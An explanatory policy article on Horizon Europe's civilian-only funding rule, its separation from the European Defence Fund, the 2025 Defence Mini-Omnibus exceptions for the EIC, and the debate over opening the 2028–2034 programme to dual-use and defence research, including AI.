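# Horizon Europe's civilian-only rule and its boundary with AI research under the European Defence Fund

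## The civilian-only rule and the two funds it separates

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation programme for 2021–2027. It gives grants to universities, research institutes and companies across most fields of science and technology, including artificial intelligence. Under its civilian-only rule, projects must focus exclusively on civil applications, so it may not fund military research. The EU funds collaborative defence research and development through the European Defence Fund (EDF), a smaller fund that runs over the same seven years. The EU is now negotiating Horizon Europe's successor for 2028–2034, and governments, companies, universities and campaign groups disagree about whether to keep the rule.

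*Regulation (EU) 2021/695*, the law behind Horizon Europe, gives the civil programme €86.1 billion, about nine times the €9.5 billion it gives the European Defence Fund (EDF). Of the civil money, €15.0 billion goes to the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers and their teams, €13.5 billion to calls on digital technology, industry and space, and €8.8 billion to the European Innovation Council, which backs start-ups and breakthrough technology. The EDF has €3.2 billion for research and €6.3 billion for development.

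The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail* gives a lower total for the EDF, "nearly €7.3 billion", but the shares it lists for research and development add up to €8 billion. The Regulation is the better source because its current text includes a 2024 amendment that reserved €1.5 billion of the EDF for strategic technologies.

Many technologies have both civil and military uses and are usually called "dual-use". The European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) applies the term to software and technology with the potential for both purposes. For example, an AI model that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs can count lorries for a road authority or find tanks for an army. Both uses may rely on the same program and differ only in the labelled pictures that engineers use to train it.

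The term has narrower meanings in some settings. EU export law, now Regulation (EU) 2021/821, uses the same basic definition but adds a list of several hundred controlled items. The European Investment Bank expects most of a promoter's revenue to come from civilian applications. The European Commission conceded in the white paper that the EU's funding programmes had never defined the term.

### Article 7(1) and where it came from

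The civilian-only rule is the first sentence of Article 7(1) of the Horizon Europe Regulation, under which research and innovation in the civil programme and the European Institute of Innovation and Technology "shall have an exclusive focus on civil applications". The next sentence forbids transfers between the civil and defence budgets, so the Commission cannot move unspent research money between the civil programme and the EDF. Article 5 gives the EDF an exclusive focus on defence research and development. Together, the two clauses rule out a single project with both civil and defence aims.

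The rule is older than Horizon Europe. The regulation for its predecessor, Horizon 2020, had the same wording, and the European Commission's *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"*, written for that programme, says that the one before it was exclusively civilian too. In June 2018 the Commission proposed that Horizon Europe should focus on civil applications, but not exclusively, while EDF research would deal only with defence. The European Parliament and the Council, the body of national governments that passes EU laws together with Parliament, rejected this looser wording and made the civil focus exclusive as well. The Commission later called this an "explicit political choice" to treat civil and defence research as entirely separate fields, with different communities, rules and markets.

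The EDF is formally part of Horizon Europe. The EU treaties call for one multiannual framework programme that sets out all of the Union's research, so Article 1 of the Regulation lists the defence fund as one of Horizon Europe's "specific programmes". Under the same article, only four of the Regulation's provisions apply to the EDF: Article 1 itself, the defence focus in Article 5, the separation in Article 7(1) and the budget figure in Article 12(1). The fund follows its own regulation for its objectives, participants and procedures. Article 1 also defines "Horizon Europe" as the civil programme unless the text specifies otherwise, which is how most people use the name. It is therefore misleading, though formally correct, to say that Horizon Europe already funds defence research.

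The wording of Article 7(1) has not changed since 2021, but *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, known as the Defence Mini-Omnibus, created a targeted exception for the EIC's company funding.

### How the Commission tests a proposal

Article 7(1) does not explain what an exclusive civil focus is, but the European Commission's short guidance note for applicants, *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (currently version 2.0, 14 September 2021), does.

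Eligibility depends first on intended use. Horizon Europe cannot fund research that applicants intend for a military application or that aims to serve military purposes.

A Horizon Europe project may develop or improve a dual-use technology as long as its makers intend the technology for civil applications. The older Horizon 2020 note was slightly stricter in tone, stating that dual-use research should be "fully motivated by, and limited to civil applications". It was also more explicit that research on sensitive subjects, such as explosives or chemical and biological hazards, had received EU funding before and could again if its purpose was civil.

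Defence companies and military organisations may join a Horizon Europe project if the work they do in it is exclusively civil. The European Commission notes that the British, Swedish and Norwegian defence research establishments and the Italian defence ministry have all taken part in funded projects. Navies can join research on maritime surveillance because in many countries they also carry out civil tasks such as search and rescue.

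The European Commission makes one notable exception based on who the partner is. Its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* exclude Chinese public universities that answer to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whatever the project is about. The Commission bases the ban on China's strategy of fusing civil and military research, on wider risks connected with China, and on Horizon Europe's own civil mandate. It does not trust a project's civil purpose to stay civil once these universities have the results.

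Applicants then declare that the proposed research has an exclusive focus on civil applications and that they will obtain any export or import licences it requires. According to *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024), a blog post for applicants to the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, the declaration on civil focus is in Part A of the standard application form. The guidance note is out of date on licences because it refers to Regulation 428/2009, which Regulation 2021/821 has replaced. The current list of controlled items is in the newer law. Licensing is separate from eligibility, and a project with a wholly civil purpose can still need a licence to send a thermal camera abroad.

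The experts who carry out the scientific review of the proposal also check its civil focus, and a project review can check both the focus and the licences again while the project is running. The note contains no scoring scale or list of warning signs. The Commission was more specific under Horizon 2020. It told applicants to set out the civil focus in the proposal's description of its objectives, and evaluators and staff could declare a proposal ineligible or out of scope on that basis.

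This kind of test depends heavily on what applicants write. It works well enough when a project has a clear product and user, but less well at the two ends of the research process, as the European Commission explained in 2024. In basic research, nobody may know yet what the results could be used for. Closer to the market, a finished civil technology may need only slight adaptation before an army can use it. Much AI research faces both difficulties. A new training method may have no particular application in view, and a trained model may need little more than new data to do a different job.

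### What the European Defence Fund pays for

Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/697*, the EDF's purpose is to make Europe's defence industry more competitive, efficient and innovative, chiefly by getting companies and institutes from different countries to work together. Its research projects must focus exclusively on defence applications, whereas Horizon Europe's must focus on civilian ones. Its development projects cover new or upgraded defence products, from design through prototypes to testing and certification, but not the production or use of weapons.

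A consortium normally needs at least three eligible organisations from three different EU or associated countries. Three of them, from at least two countries, must also be independent of one another, so that a single group cannot fill the places with its own subsidiaries. Feasibility studies and projects on disruptive defence technologies are exempt from this minimum, and calls for disruptive technologies accept two organisations from two countries.

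Funded participants must have their seat, top management and project facilities in the EU or an associated country. A company controlled by any other country, or by an organisation based in one, can take part only if its host government approves guarantees, for instance that no outsider will gain access to sensitive information. Partners from elsewhere may cooperate at their own expense. The associated countries are the European Free Trade Association members in the European Economic Area, in practice Norway, and, since December 2025, Ukraine. The European Commission's *EDF 2025 call results* include organisations from both countries among the 634 participants.

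Horizon Europe is far more open than the EDF. Organisations from any country can generally take part, though not necessarily with EU money, and individual calls can narrow this. Horizon Europe also requires open access to publications from its projects. EDF participants own their results, but after a research project they must hand over a special report, which national authorities may use for their armed forces, security services or intelligence services. They must also notify the Commission before transferring ownership of results to anyone outside the associated countries.

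The European Defence Fund's rules require more from governments as a project gets closer to a usable weapon or vehicle. The fund can cover the full cost of research but normally only 20% of the cost of a prototype, with bonuses for smaller companies and some joint projects. From the prototype stage on, the consortium must prove with documents from national authorities that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. The rules also require ethics screening and limit funding for autonomous weapons.

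Much of what the EDF supports involves AI. The European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025) lists information superiority, situational awareness and the design of equipment among the uses of AI in funded projects. Some of the clearest examples are the fund's "technological challenges", in which several teams build systems for the same task and an independent organiser tests them all on the same data. The organiser withholds the test data until the trial, because a system already trained on it would score too well.

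The 2026 challenge is about swarms of small robots and drones that detect threats on the ground. The fund set aside €23 million for the competing teams, up to €4.6 million per proposal, and €7 million for the organiser. According to the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025), the aim is to protect soldiers. The machines should spread out over an area, combine data from their cameras, radar and microphones, recognise known kinds of threat and warn a human operator. They should be able to navigate with or without satellite signals. Each team must enter the test campaigns, share sensor data from the field trials and describe the systems it submits.

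Earlier rounds dealt with technologies that have obvious civilian counterparts. *Technological challenges*, from EUDIS, the EDF's scheme for innovators and smaller companies, lists a 2024 challenge on robust drone navigation and satellite image analysis, with nine participating projects, including SWARMER and NAVISENSE-X. The 2025 challenge was on privacy-preserving dialogue between people and AI systems. A bank or a hospital might want a similar system, but the European Commission (2025) said the dialogue systems proposed that year were meant to support intelligence gathering, operational planning and tactical decisions.

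Another 2026 topic, which has no such counterpart, calls for an AI framework for military decision-making and training, supported by modelling and simulation. BeHorizon's *EDF 2026 what the calls are really asking for* gives the topic's budget as €16 million, with up to €8 million per proposal, and the work includes operational planning and wargames.

### A worked example: finding people in smoke

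In a hypothetical case, a university, a drone manufacturer and a city fire service, each from a different EU country, want to build a vision model that lets small drones find people in smoke. They plan to train it on ordinary and thermal images from burning buildings and deliver a tested detector that marks each person's position on a rescue crew's screen. Because the purpose is civil, the partners can apply to Horizon Europe, perhaps under its civil security calls. The table shows what happens if they change one thing at a time.

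| Change to the project | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defence research institute joins to run the smoke tests | Horizon Europe | Its work in the project is still for fire rescue |
| A navy's search-and-rescue unit tries out the detector at sea | Horizon Europe | The navy is doing a civil task |
| A reviewer remarks that the model could also find soldiers | Horizon Europe | A possible military use is not an intended one |
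| The aim becomes finding wounded soldiers on a battlefield | EDF | The research now serves a military purpose |
| The partners promise a version that picks out armed people for an army's command system | EDF | The deliverable is for military use |
| Half the work is for fire services and half for an army | Neither, as a single project | Each fund requires an exclusive focus |

The rule separates civil from military purposes, so using the drone to help wounded soldiers would count as military even though it would save lives. The EDF's 2025 programme had a dedicated topic on autonomous triage and evacuation.

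A project's deliverables matter mainly as evidence of its purpose. Resistance to radio jamming, for example, is useful to an army and appears as an option in the 2026 swarm topic, but a fire service could also want it, so on its own it would not move the project from one fund to the other. A classifier that separates armed from unarmed people is harder to explain as a rescue tool, though a police force might try. An interface to an army's command system leaves little doubt that the purpose is military.

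Horizon Europe applications normally include a plan for exploiting the results, which can also reveal a military aim. If that plan named armed forces as the intended customers, it would contradict the declaration in the same application, even if every experiment took place in a civilian setting. An army may still take an interest after the partners finish a civil project. Article 7(1) covers the activities that the programme pays for, and neither the article nor the guidance note bars a later military use that nobody planned. The EDF can fund work to adapt civilian technologies to defence requirements. The European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025) announced two "spin-in" topics for this purpose in 2026, on a turbofan engine and on protecting seabed infrastructure.

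The practical way to fund the project that is half civil and half military is to divide it. The partners could apply to Horizon Europe for the fire-rescue detector and to the EDF for the army version. Since December 2025 the EDF may also add money to a project that already has a grant from another EU programme, but the two contributions cannot cover the same costs. Each contribution also stays under the rules of its own programme, so the civil share would still have to be exclusively civil.

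Besides having a military purpose, the project would need to fit an open EDF call and have eligible partners. The university, the manufacturer and the fire service come from three countries and would meet the minimum number. If the drone manufacturer belonged to an American group, however, it would need guarantees approved by its own country's government before it could receive any money. Horizon Europe's general rules would not have required these guarantees for the fire-rescue version.

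## The case for opening Horizon Europe to dual-use research, and what has changed so far

Supporters of dual-use funding see the need to split a project this way as a flaw in the system. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU research commissioner, made their case in July 2025 when she presented the Commission's proposal for FP10, the 2028–2034 programme. "The division between civil and defence applications is very often artificial," she said, according to the research-policy news service Science|Business. She also said Europe could not miss out on research that might make its people safer.

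An expert group led by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister, had gone further in September 2024. It regarded almost all research as dual-use for two reasons, according to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2025), a briefing for research ministers. The first was that general technologies such as AI, the internet, drones and robots end up everywhere, including in armies. The second was that a modern army needs so many things, from health care to nutrition, that almost any field of research can be useful to it. The group also argued that European countries will have to spend more on defence anyway, so they should try to get innovation out of the money.

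The European Commission's white paper of January 2024 gave more practical reasons. Armed forces increasingly use technology from the civilian sector, where private companies invest more and develop products faster. Horizon Europe offers public bodies money to buy innovative technology, but the civilian-only rule stops defence ministries from applying if they want the technology for defence. The Commission also complained that other parts of the world often exploit Europe's most promising inventions, partly because the inventors cannot find a first customer at home.

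In AI, the split can mean that the EU pays for similar work twice. Horizon Europe might fund one team to train drones to navigate without satellite signals for mountain rescue, while the EDF funds another to do much the same for an army.

Horizon Europe already funds dual-use technology with a civil purpose, so the claim that nearly everything is dual-use is a weaker argument for changing the rule than it seems. The rule excludes projects intended from the start for both civil and defence markets, but the white paper contains no estimate of how many good ones have been turned away. Technology can also move between civil and defence use through other schemes. Since 2023, EIC Transition has accepted proposals to turn EDF results into civilian products. The EDF's innovation scheme offered €224 million in 2023, partly to bring civil results into defence. Applications to its open calls for small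 companies and disruptive technologies more than doubled in a year, which suggests that smaller companies want to work on defence, but also that the EDF can already reach them.

### War and the shortage of capital

Russia's war against Ukraine made the case urgent. In the preamble to the Defence Mini-Omnibus, EU lawmakers wrote that the war had exposed member states to a high risk of conventional military threats, and that the EU urgently needed to spend more on defence research and industry. They also wrote that small companies and start-ups find it harder to raise money in defence than in other sectors because investors see it as risky. They considered the EU's existing programmes, including the EDF, to lack the "scale, flexibility or speed" to help.

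The EDF's support for joint research and development is of limited use to a start-up that already has a working drone and needs tens of millions of euros for a factory. Such a company may want an equity investor. According to the European Innovation Council (2026), no EU funding programme had previously invested directly in the equity of defence companies.

The lawmakers' text shows that one form of support was missing, but it doesn't give figures for the shortage of capital or for how many sound companies failed without that support. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were still warning about the problem in November 2026, according to Euronews' *EU defence start-ups face funding and bureaucracy traps, MEPs warn* (2026).

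Some supporters think the rule is outdated. Eszter Lakos, a Hungarian MEP, said in September 2025 that it was time for a broader view "after 40 years of a purely civilian focus", according to Science|Business' *Parliament divided over dual use*. She wanted a specifically European approach to dual use, funded by FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), the industrial fund proposed for the same years.

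### The three options of January 2024

In its white paper, the European Commission set out three options for addressing these complaints and invited comments on them until 30 April 2024. Two months before the paper came out, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that civilian work was producing a great deal of innovation with defence applications and that the EU now had to "connect the dots".

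Option 1 was to keep the law and make better use of it. Officials would search project databases for civil results that armed forces could use, and for defence results with civilian uses. They could label calls or projects with dual-use potential, run more calls to transfer results between civil and defence research, and coordinate the two work programmes earlier. The Commission and the European Investment Bank would try to agree on a definition of dual-use so that they could invest together. These changes could begin immediately, but each project would still need a purpose that was either civil or military.

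Option 2 was to replace "exclusive focus" with "focus" in selected parts of the next programme, for example where dual-use technologies were most common. The rest would stay exclusively civil and largely open to partners worldwide. The Commission expected this option to attract more companies and save excellent proposals that did not aim only at civilian uses, but it also expected some civil researchers to have concerns about joining the calls. Officials would have to work out new arrangements for classified information, foreign-controlled participants, intellectual property, open science and academic freedom.

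Under option 3, dual-use research would get a separate instrument with its own budget and rules. The instrument might include flagship projects that were "dual-use by design", such as autonomous vehicles for both defence and border control. Lawmakers could fix the dual-use budget in advance, which would show how much was left for purely civil research. However, it would then be difficult to move money later. The Commission also feared duplication and another set of rules for applicants.

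The Commission had a more basic doubt about the flagship projects: civil and military buyers usually specify such different requirements that very few products could suit both without becoming harder to sell to one of them. This is a problem for the view that the division is artificial. Two products may share an AI model and still need different sensors, security, testing and certification, and much of the development cost may come from those differences.

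### What the Defence Mini-Omnibus changed

The EU made the first exceptions in the current programme, before deciding on the next one. Parliament approved the Defence Mini-Omnibus on 16 December 2025 by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus’ of legislative amendments* (2025). The Mini-Omnibus has applied since 23 December. It is in effect a small version of option 2, since it keeps the general rule in Article 7(1) but adds two exceptions to it in Article 48, which governs the EIC Accelerator.

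One exception covers the Accelerator's ordinary grants to and investments in single companies, which "may include potential dual-use applications, while advancing civilian application use". A company may therefore plan to sell to an army, but it must also develop a civilian use.

The other covers the Accelerator's scale-up scheme, which makes larger investments in growing companies. It may now support "innovation in critical defence technologies", even if the company has no civilian product. Under the law, this support need only encourage innovations with dual-use potential "where appropriate". The scheme is part of the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), which directs money from 11 EU programmes towards critical technologies. STEP previously covered digital technology, clean technology and biotechnology, and the Mini-Omnibus added defence.

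The drone manufacturer in the earlier example could now apply on its own to the Accelerator with a detector for both fire services and armies. It still could not develop that detector with the university and the fire service in a collaborative Horizon Europe project. The rest of the programme, including European Research Council grants, remains exclusively civil.

The lawmakers set different limits on who can take part in dual-use projects and in projects on critical defence technologies. For dual-use projects, companies from the EU and all countries associated to Horizon Europe can normally still take part, but the Commission may narrow this in the work programme, the document that sets out the calls and their conditions. For critical defence technologies, the law limits participation to companies from the EU, Ukraine and the European Economic Area (EEA) countries associated to Horizon Europe,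 in practice Norway and Iceland. Companies controlled by any other country need the same kind of guarantees as in the EDF.

The exceptions apply only to the current budget period, and the lawmakers wrote that the exceptions did not prejudge the talks on the next one. The Commission must include the exceptions in its regular monitoring of Horizon Europe. Repayments from an earlier EIC pilot, which would otherwise have returned to the EU budget, can now go back into the EIC's investment fund, giving it more money for civil, dual-use or defence projects.

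The same regulation opened other civil programmes to defence, with an emphasis on AI. The Digital Europe Programme, which helps organisations adopt digital technology, may now support dual-use projects, and defence is among the public services it can help to use AI. The lawmakers also want "AI Gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI models, to become key infrastructure for defence AI. A military AI developer may therefore benefit from civil EU programmes without receiving a Horizon Europe research grant.

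### The EIC's 2026 calls

Companies could not apply under the new exceptions until the Commission amended the EIC work programme on 17 June 2026, almost six months after the law took effect.

The European Innovation Council (EIC) defines "dual-use" in commercial terms. According to its *FAQs*, a dual-use innovation must have a credible business case that addresses demand from both civilian and defence markets, including purchases by defence buyers. Sales to police forces, border guards or civil protection services count as civilian.

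This definition is much narrower than the one in the white paper, which only required the potential for both uses. Under the EIC's definition, an AI company remains civilian if its image-recognition software could obviously help an army but it does not plan to sell the software to one. The test is also easier to apply, since evaluators can look at customers and contracts instead of imagining every possible use of a model. Dual-use applications face the same criteria as civilian ones and get no preference.

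Companies whose products mainly serve defence have a call of their own, STEP Scale Up Defence. The conditions differ as follows.

| | Dual-use applications | Defence call |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | EIC Accelerator or STEP Scale Up | STEP Scale Up Defence |
| Business case | Demand from civilian and defence buyers | Mainly defence, with credible interest from defence users |
| Funding | Grants of up to €2.5 million and equity of up to €30 million | Equity only, €10–30 million |
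| Where the company may be based | EU or associated countries, unless the work programme restricts this | EU, Ukraine, or EEA countries associated to Horizon Europe |

The European Innovation Council's €30 million figure for dual-use companies covers the Accelerator and STEP Scale Up together, so it does not show how much equity the Accelerator can provide on its own.

The defence call has a budget of €100 million for 2026, enough for three to ten companies. That is a little over 1% of the EIC's seven-year budget of €8.8 billion. The call covers 11 areas, including missiles, air combat and military medicine. The area for cyber and electronic warfare includes AI for command and control, and the area for drones includes swarming systems.

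The European Innovation Council (EIC) intends to finance these companies alongside other investors. Its *EIC STEP Scale Up Defence* requires a company to be raising at least €50 million in total, and a single qualified investor must already have promised at least 20% of it. In the EIC's example, a drone company wants €100 million. A venture capital fund commits €20 million before the company applies, the EIC adds €20 million, and other investors provide the remaining €60 million.

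This requirement uses public money to attract private capital, but it excludes companies that no large investor will back, so the companies hurt most by investors' reluctance may be the least able to apply. Applicants must meet additional ethics requirements, including one on human control of weapons.

Companies could apply from 30 June to 28 October 2026. The EIC expects results in early 2027 and expects to continue supporting defence innovation that year. Until it has made some investments, there is little evidence on whether the exception attracts private money or mainly supports companies that would have raised it anyway.

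Parliament has also backed a defence programme called AGILE. The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026) describes how it would give smaller companies fast grants and access to testing and certification, and support projects that adapt civilian technology for defence. MEPs approved it in October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, and the Council still had to give its final endorsement. Programmes like AGILE could meet some of the need without changing the purpose of civil research funding.

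### Three positions on the next programme

The Commission's proposal of July 2025 goes well beyond the selected parts in option 2. The Commission had earlier suggested an exemption only for the EIC, but Zaharieva said that the whole of FP10 would be "open to dual use by default". Projects could have both civil and military aims but would not have to. The European Research Council would continue to fund research that scientists choose themselves.

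The proposal treats the EIC differently, because it would also allow the EIC Accelerator to fund defence-focused projects. The Commission wants the EIC to follow the example of DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, in supporting defence and dual-use start-ups. The Commission also wants to organise collaborative research around the ECF's four policy areas, one of which covers security, the defence industry and space. Science|Business noted at the time that it was still unclear how much the ECF would influence research calls.

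National research ministers discussed the proposal on 30 September 2025 and supported dual-use projects subject to safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual use projects in Horizon Europe*. Lithuania's minister, Regina Valutytė, suggested using the Mini-Omnibus as a pilot to inform the next programme. That has been difficult because the governments settled their position in June 2026, just as the EIC was opening its first defence call.

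That position, a partial general approach, keeps the opening but limits defence spending. According to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), a note on the compromise text, "dual-use by design" becomes a principle of the whole programme. The note does not define the phrase. In 2024 the Commission used it for products planned for both civilian and defence markets from the start, and expected very few of them to succeed. If the Council means the same thing, it is asking for more than Zaharieva's "default", which would only stop excluding projects with a military aim.

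The Council would also let the EIC support defence-focused critical technology, using no more than a set share of the budget for the innovation part of the programme. The note does not give the size of that share, and the governments have left provisions with budgetary implications out of their agreement for now. A new article on research security would allow restrictions on participants and results where there is a risk, while keeping research "as open as possible".

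Austria accepted the Council's text and supported dual-use research, but regretted that Horizon Europe would also pay for research with exclusively military aims. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), it said that this money should come from the ECF, which would take over the EDF's work, and admitted that it had not persuaded enough other governments.

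Parliament's views are less clear. René Repasi, the German Social Democrat leading Parliament's work on the law that implements the programme, questioned whether a bigger budget was "such a great gift" if it limited how researchers work, according to Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*. The committee on security and defence, which advises on the proposal, focused more on who should take part. In March 2026 it voted by 29 to 5, with one abstention, to exclude Turkey from the defence-related parts, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cypriot MEP proposal to exclude Turkey from defence programme approved* (2026).

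Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, is rapporteur for ITRE, Parliament's committee on industry, research and energy, which is the lead committee. His *Draft Report* (Ehler, 2026) proposed replacing the Commission's passage on a DARPA-like approach for defence and dual-use start-ups with one on an "ARPA-like" approach. The new passage does not mention defence and would give EIC programme managers more freedom to take risks. Ehler justified the change by citing Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which called for such autonomy. The amendment is therefore weak evidence that he opposes dual-use funding, and the committee could change the draft.

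ITRE adopted its position on 10 November 2026, two months later than planned, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) lists the committee's main demands as a budget of €200 billion, compared with the Commission's €175 billion, strong guarantees for the European Research Council and the EIC, and a council of independent experts to advise on collaborative research. Dual-use is not on that list, so the large majority is little indication of how MEPs would decide on it.

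On the same occasion, ITRE backed increasing the ECF from €234 billion to €264 billion, with new support for areas such as defence research, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). Austria would like this fund to pay for exclusively military projects.

After the committee vote, the full Parliament still had to approve ITRE's position on Horizon Europe. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), dated 27 November, lists no vote on the programme, but it covers only the highlights of that month's second session. Parliament and the Council can start negotiating only once the Council has completed its own mandate, including the overall level of funding.

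## The case for keeping Horizon Europe civilian

Opponents of the change object to different things. Most university associations accept that Europe will do more defence research, but they want the EDF or its successor to pay for it. Some NGOs, campaigners and academics object to military research itself, whichever fund pays for it.

In the Commission's 2024 consultation on three options, research institutions, NGOs and individual citizens mostly chose option 1, which kept the law as it was, according to Science|Business. Companies, business associations and some public authorities were more open to option 2. Hardly any respondents wanted option 3, a separate dual-use instrument.

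A few research organisations cautiously favoured opening the programme. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology thought option 2 worth exploring because it would build long-term expertise in fields that matter to both civil and military systems, such as AI and sensors. Science Europe, which represents research funders and research organisations, did not clearly favour any option and insisted on enough money for basic research.

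Organisations chose whether to respond, so the results are a guide to organised opinion in early 2024, not to the views of researchers in general. The Commission proposed the EIC exception a year later. Mitchell (2025) reported for University World News that Emmanuelle Gardan, director of the Coimbra Group, an association of long-established universities, complained that the Commission had not consulted them or referred to the 2024 results.

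### What the university associations would accept

The associations differ on how much dual-use research FP10 should fund. The European University Association (EUA, 2026), which has more than 900 members, welcomed much of the Council's June 2026 text but objected that dual-use work could now appear anywhere in the programme. It wants to limit such work to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. It is most concerned about Pillar I, which contains the European Research Council and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. It also opposes defence-only projects in the EIC, even with the spending cap the Council added.

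CESAER, an association of universities of science and technology, wants FP10 to keep its civil focus. It would like more universities to take part in the EDF, but not at the expense of FP10's budget. In *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026), CESAER agreed with supporters of opening the programme that almost all advanced technology in strategic fields could have military uses, and concluded that "dual-use" is therefore a poor basis for deciding which fund should pay.

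CESAER proposed a scale of "defence-proximity" instead. Research with little connection to defence would stay in FP10 under open conditions. Restrictions would increase as the work, its context and its partners moved closer to defence. Beyond the lowest levels, a project could transfer to the EDF's successor. A university's work on detecting people through smoke would be near the bottom of the scale, and connecting the detector to an army's command system would be near the top. Officials would not have to label a whole technology civil or military, but they would still have to decide when a project should leave FP10. CESAER is still collecting examples from its members and has not defined the levels.

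The 24-member League of European Research Universities (LERU) preferred option 1 in 2024. In *Options for enhancing support for research and development*, it suggested that projects should be exclusively civil at the application stage. If a military use emerged later and the partners agreed, the EDF could fund its development. LERU argued that this would bring many of the benefits the Commission expected from option 2 without changing the rule.

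By 2026 LERU was concentrating on safeguards. It wanted primarily military research to stay in defence programmes and any opening of FP10 to dual-use research to be phased, according to ERA Portal Austria's *LERU requests safeguards for dual-use research in FP10* (2026). That summer, the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities similarly argued that dual-use research should be a carefully governed exception, mainly for technologies closer to the market (ERA Portal Austria, *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research*, 2026).

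These four associations and three others had already agreed on a common position in December 2025. In Coimbra Group's *Joint amendments to the FP10 legal texts* (2025), they accepted FP10 funding for critical technologies with "civil or dual-use potential" and said that other funds could support defence-oriented work. They did not draft a new civil clause, but in a note in CESAER's *Joint amendments FP10* (2025), they complained that the Commission had dropped the old one without explaining which parts of the programme would fund dual-use projects, how, or with what safeguards.

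The associations therefore agree with the Commission more than their criticism suggests. They disagree with it mainly about how widely projects should be able to pursue military aims and about defence-only projects in the EIC.

### Publications and foreign partners

University researchers normally publish their results, and their careers depend on it. In *Defence Research in European Universities*, a paper for LERU, Geraint Rees (2026), a vice-provost at University College London, writes that the funder of defence research usually decides whether results are classified, and can do so after the research has begun. The university cannot publish classified results, so the researchers have less to show when they apply for promotion.

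AI researchers could face such limits without intending to work on defence. Rees gives the example of machine-learning techniques for medical imaging, which might come under export controls because they are also useful for reconnaissance. He does not say how often this happens.

Dual-use projects may also exclude foreign partners. LERU pointed out that the EU had kept Britain and Switzerland out of Horizon Europe's work on quantum technology, and that this had harmed established research networks. That happened while the programme was exclusively civil, so keeping the civilian-only rule would not prevent similar exclusions. Dropping it, though, would give the Commission more reasons to make them. To reduce the damage, LERU suggested a list of safe countries. In other countries, only named organisations would need advance approval.

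Supporters of opening the programme think that universities can manage these conflicts. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, a 2025 expert group report for the Commission, recommended including dual-use research in FP10 on the principle "as open as possible, as secure as necessary". It also recommended that research institutions set up ethics and safety committees. The principle does not settle who decides how much security is necessary, and universities fear that others will decide. The Guild therefore wants minimal restrictions on early-stage research.

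### Export controls and security costs

EU export law covers civil projects too, but it exempts basic scientific research, meaning work without a specific practical aim. Authorities and universities can decide what is exempt using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic principles to a finished system. Research at the first two levels is usually exempt.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in 2026 that this method may work less well for "dual-use by design" research. A team might consider military applications while its work is still at the lowest levels, and it is unclear when the exemption would then apply. SIPRI also noted that taking money from a dual-use call does not automatically bring research under export controls, which legally depend on the item, its user and its use.

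Universities would need people who can make these judgements, and many lack an internal system for complying with export law. Some projects would also need secure rooms and staff with security clearance. Rees argues that such investments are hard to reverse because they create jobs and research groups that depend on further defence funding. A university might start with civilian cybersecurity, take on grants that each focus more on defence, and become a defence research centre without ever having decided to.

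Ministers who support dual-use funding admit that it creates extra work. When they discussed FP10 in September 2025, Slovakia's state secretary, Ján Hrinko, called for stronger protection of research data because dual-use projects can attract "external threats", according to Agence Europe. His Romanian colleague, Andrei Alexandru, wanted clear rules on who must obtain licences.

Some universities already have experience with dual-use research. At a workshop reported by YERUN (2026), a network of young research universities, a dean from the Norwegian university USN described how her institution conducts such research with industry. Others would need time and money to catch up, and LERU wants the EU to pay for some of the expertise. CESAER suggests that the Commission state in each call, where it can, whether the work is likely to fall under export controls, so that applicants know before they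 choose their partners.

### The fear of a raid on the research budget

LERU has complained most publicly about money. In April 2025 its secretary-general, Kurt Deketelaere, said it was unacceptable for the research budget to be "raided each time a new political priority arises". He was responding to the planned EIC exception, which he feared would gradually "contaminate" the whole programme, as Mitchell reported.

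LERU warned in its response to the white paper that setting aside part of a fixed budget for dual-use technology would leave less for subjects such as climate change and migration. Armies also tend to want technology that is nearly ready to use, so money could move from basic to applied research even if the total stayed the same.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that the proposal concerned only the EIC Accelerator. He said the scheme already supported many companies with potentially dual-use technology, including in drones and AI, and the change would clarify that they could keep this support if they developed defence applications. The change to the current programme was limited to the Accelerator, but the Commission's July 2025 proposal for the next programme was not.

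The preamble to the Defence Mini-Omnibus also gives Deketelaere some support. In it, EU lawmakers described using EU funding programmes for dual-use and defence technology as a step towards European defence readiness, in addition to higher national defence spending.

It is uncertain how much funding civil research would lose. The Commission's proposed budget for FP10 is about twice that of Horizon Europe, so civil research funding could grow even if some of the money went to defence. The proposal sets aside €6.4 billion, less than 4% of the total, for collaborative research linked to security, the defence industry and space. Other parts of the programme could also fund dual-use research, so total dual-use spending could be higher. Basic research has less protection. According to Agence Europe's *European university associations fear for funding of basic research*, only the European Research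 Council would explicitly fund it, with €31.5 billion over seven years.

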